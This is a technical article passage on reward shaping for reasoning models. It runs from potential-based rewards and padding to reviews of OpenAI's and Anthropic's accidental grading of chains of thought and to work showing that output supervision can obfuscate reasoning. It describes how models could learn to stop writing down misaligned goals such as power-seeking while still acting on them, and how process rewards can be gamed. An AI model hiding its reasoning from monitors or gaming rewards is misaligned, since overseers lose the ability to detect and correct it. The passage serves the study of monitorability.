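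In the padding example, let the potential be the estimated chance of a right answer, with γ = 1 and a starting value of 0.5. A step that sets up the right equation and raises the estimate to 0.8 earns +0.3. A step that restates the question leaves the estimate unchanged and earns nothing. At the end, the potential drops to zero, which cancels the gains from earlier steps and subtracts the starting 0.5. A right answer therefore totals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a wrong one totals −0.5, regardless of the number of steps. The direct method now averages 0.4 and the padded one 0.3.

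Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. One such change is adding a bonus for a favoured kind of action. *HarnessMDP* (2026), on training the software that controls a language agent, avoids such bonuses for this reason.

Potential-based rewards are safe because they add so little. With γ = 1, the extra rewards from step t onward add up to −Φ(s_t), which is already fixed when the model chooses that step. This sum doesn't change the average update, by the identity behind the policy gradient. At most, it reduces the noise, as subtracting the average score does. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result, that for learners that store value estimates, such rewards lead to the same updates as starting with different estimates.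 Potential-based rewards can therefore speed up learning, but they can't teach a model to prefer sound reasoning if unsound reasoning earns as much.

Trainers often use the formula without meeting all its conditions. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, makes the model answer before and after using a tool and rewards the improvement, which is a difference in potentials. But it applies the signal to whole trajectories and then normalises it as GRPO does, so the paper treats the theorem as support for the general idea, not as a guarantee.

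### Useful steps and good-looking steps

A trainer can score a reasoning step by how much it improves the chance of a right answer or by how convincing a grader finds it. These scores can differ. For example, restating the question looks reasonable but doesn't improve the chance of a right answer, and cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right value even though it looks wrong. Yu and colleagues' reward for causal importance instead measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning text.

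*SHAPE* (2026) scores the usefulness of reasoning with a potential that rises as the model gets closer to a solution. It also makes the discount depend on length, so that progress per token matters. For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean can find the first invalid step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises with each valid step, collapses at the first error and then stays flat. Fluent wording can't influence Lean, but a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion.

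Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark a step "positive" if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, and "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress. Early on, labellers extended solutions one approved step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made little progress.

Their final reward model treated neutral steps as positive, which worked slightly better for choosing solutions. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, which avoided rewarding length. At 98% per step, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step solution 0.67. Adding the probabilities instead would give the longer solution twice the score of the shorter one and so reward padding.

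*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. The consequences can be more serious when the reasoning contains evidence of misbehaviour, because penalising a model for mentioning bad intentions can remove the mention without removing the behaviour.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026, its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that some had been graded anyway. A new automated check found that the reward had sometimes depended on graders with access to the reasoning. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not the newer GPT-5.5.

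OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the affected graders' scores. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

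OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. Several experiments used too little training to change the properties the researchers measured. All but one of these experiments included more affected samples than the training of any released model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader gives a lower score only in those cases. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Neither of OpenAI's two main tests would likely detect this, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

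Even weak pressure on the reasoning can add up over a large training run. In the review's hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, up to 1.5 billion tokens would be affected if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores. OpenAI has not published the size of its runs, and different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds, so its experiments can't settle whether rare admissions would disappear.

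The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that this training had taught the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals. Even if it had, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions that the models had to plan in writing. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the models' goals, including evidence that could have warned them about later models.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error affected the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding it.

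### How judging only the output affects the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) identifies two ways that rewarding safe-looking outputs can also make the reasoning look safe.

First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. An update that makes careful wording more likely in the output can also make it more likely in the reasoning, even if the reasoning has no influence on the output. Zhu and colleagues found a similar spillover in Qwen3, where training without a reasoning block made the model's responses more like those of its thinking mode.

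Second, the model bases its output partly on its reasoning, so the reward can depend on the reasoning even if the judge never sees it. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought look safe and half do not. A judge reads only the outputs and approves 90% of those that follow safe-looking reasoning and 60% of the rest. As in the plan-or-filler example, the average push towards safe-looking reasoning is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.075. If both kinds of reasoning led to approval equally often, this push would be zero and only the effect of shared weights would remain.

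Scoring the reasoning changes it through ordinary credit assignment, and the change isn't always harmful. If the reasoning looks safer because the model has stopped considering a harmful action, the training has worked. If the model has only stopped writing about the action and still takes it in a form the judge misses, people who read the reasoning have lost a warning.

A remedy for one mechanism may leave the other in place. A trainer could apply the reward for safe-looking outputs only to the output tokens, but this could still change the reasoning because both use the same weights. Separate networks for reasoning and output would avoid that, but the reasoning network could still get credit for leading to approved outputs. Withholding the reward from the reasoning tokens could also have a drawback, because reasoning that helps the model find a safe answer would no longer get credit.

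*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tests two remedies, one for each mechanism. It reports that, compared with ordinary training, the remedies improved monitorability, task performance or both, and made neither worse.

It is unclear how large either effect is in the training of leading models. Guan and colleagues found no meaningful loss of monitorability in OpenAI's two large runs, but an average score can miss a change in rare statements. Redwood's reviewer thinks spillover may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did, and warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.
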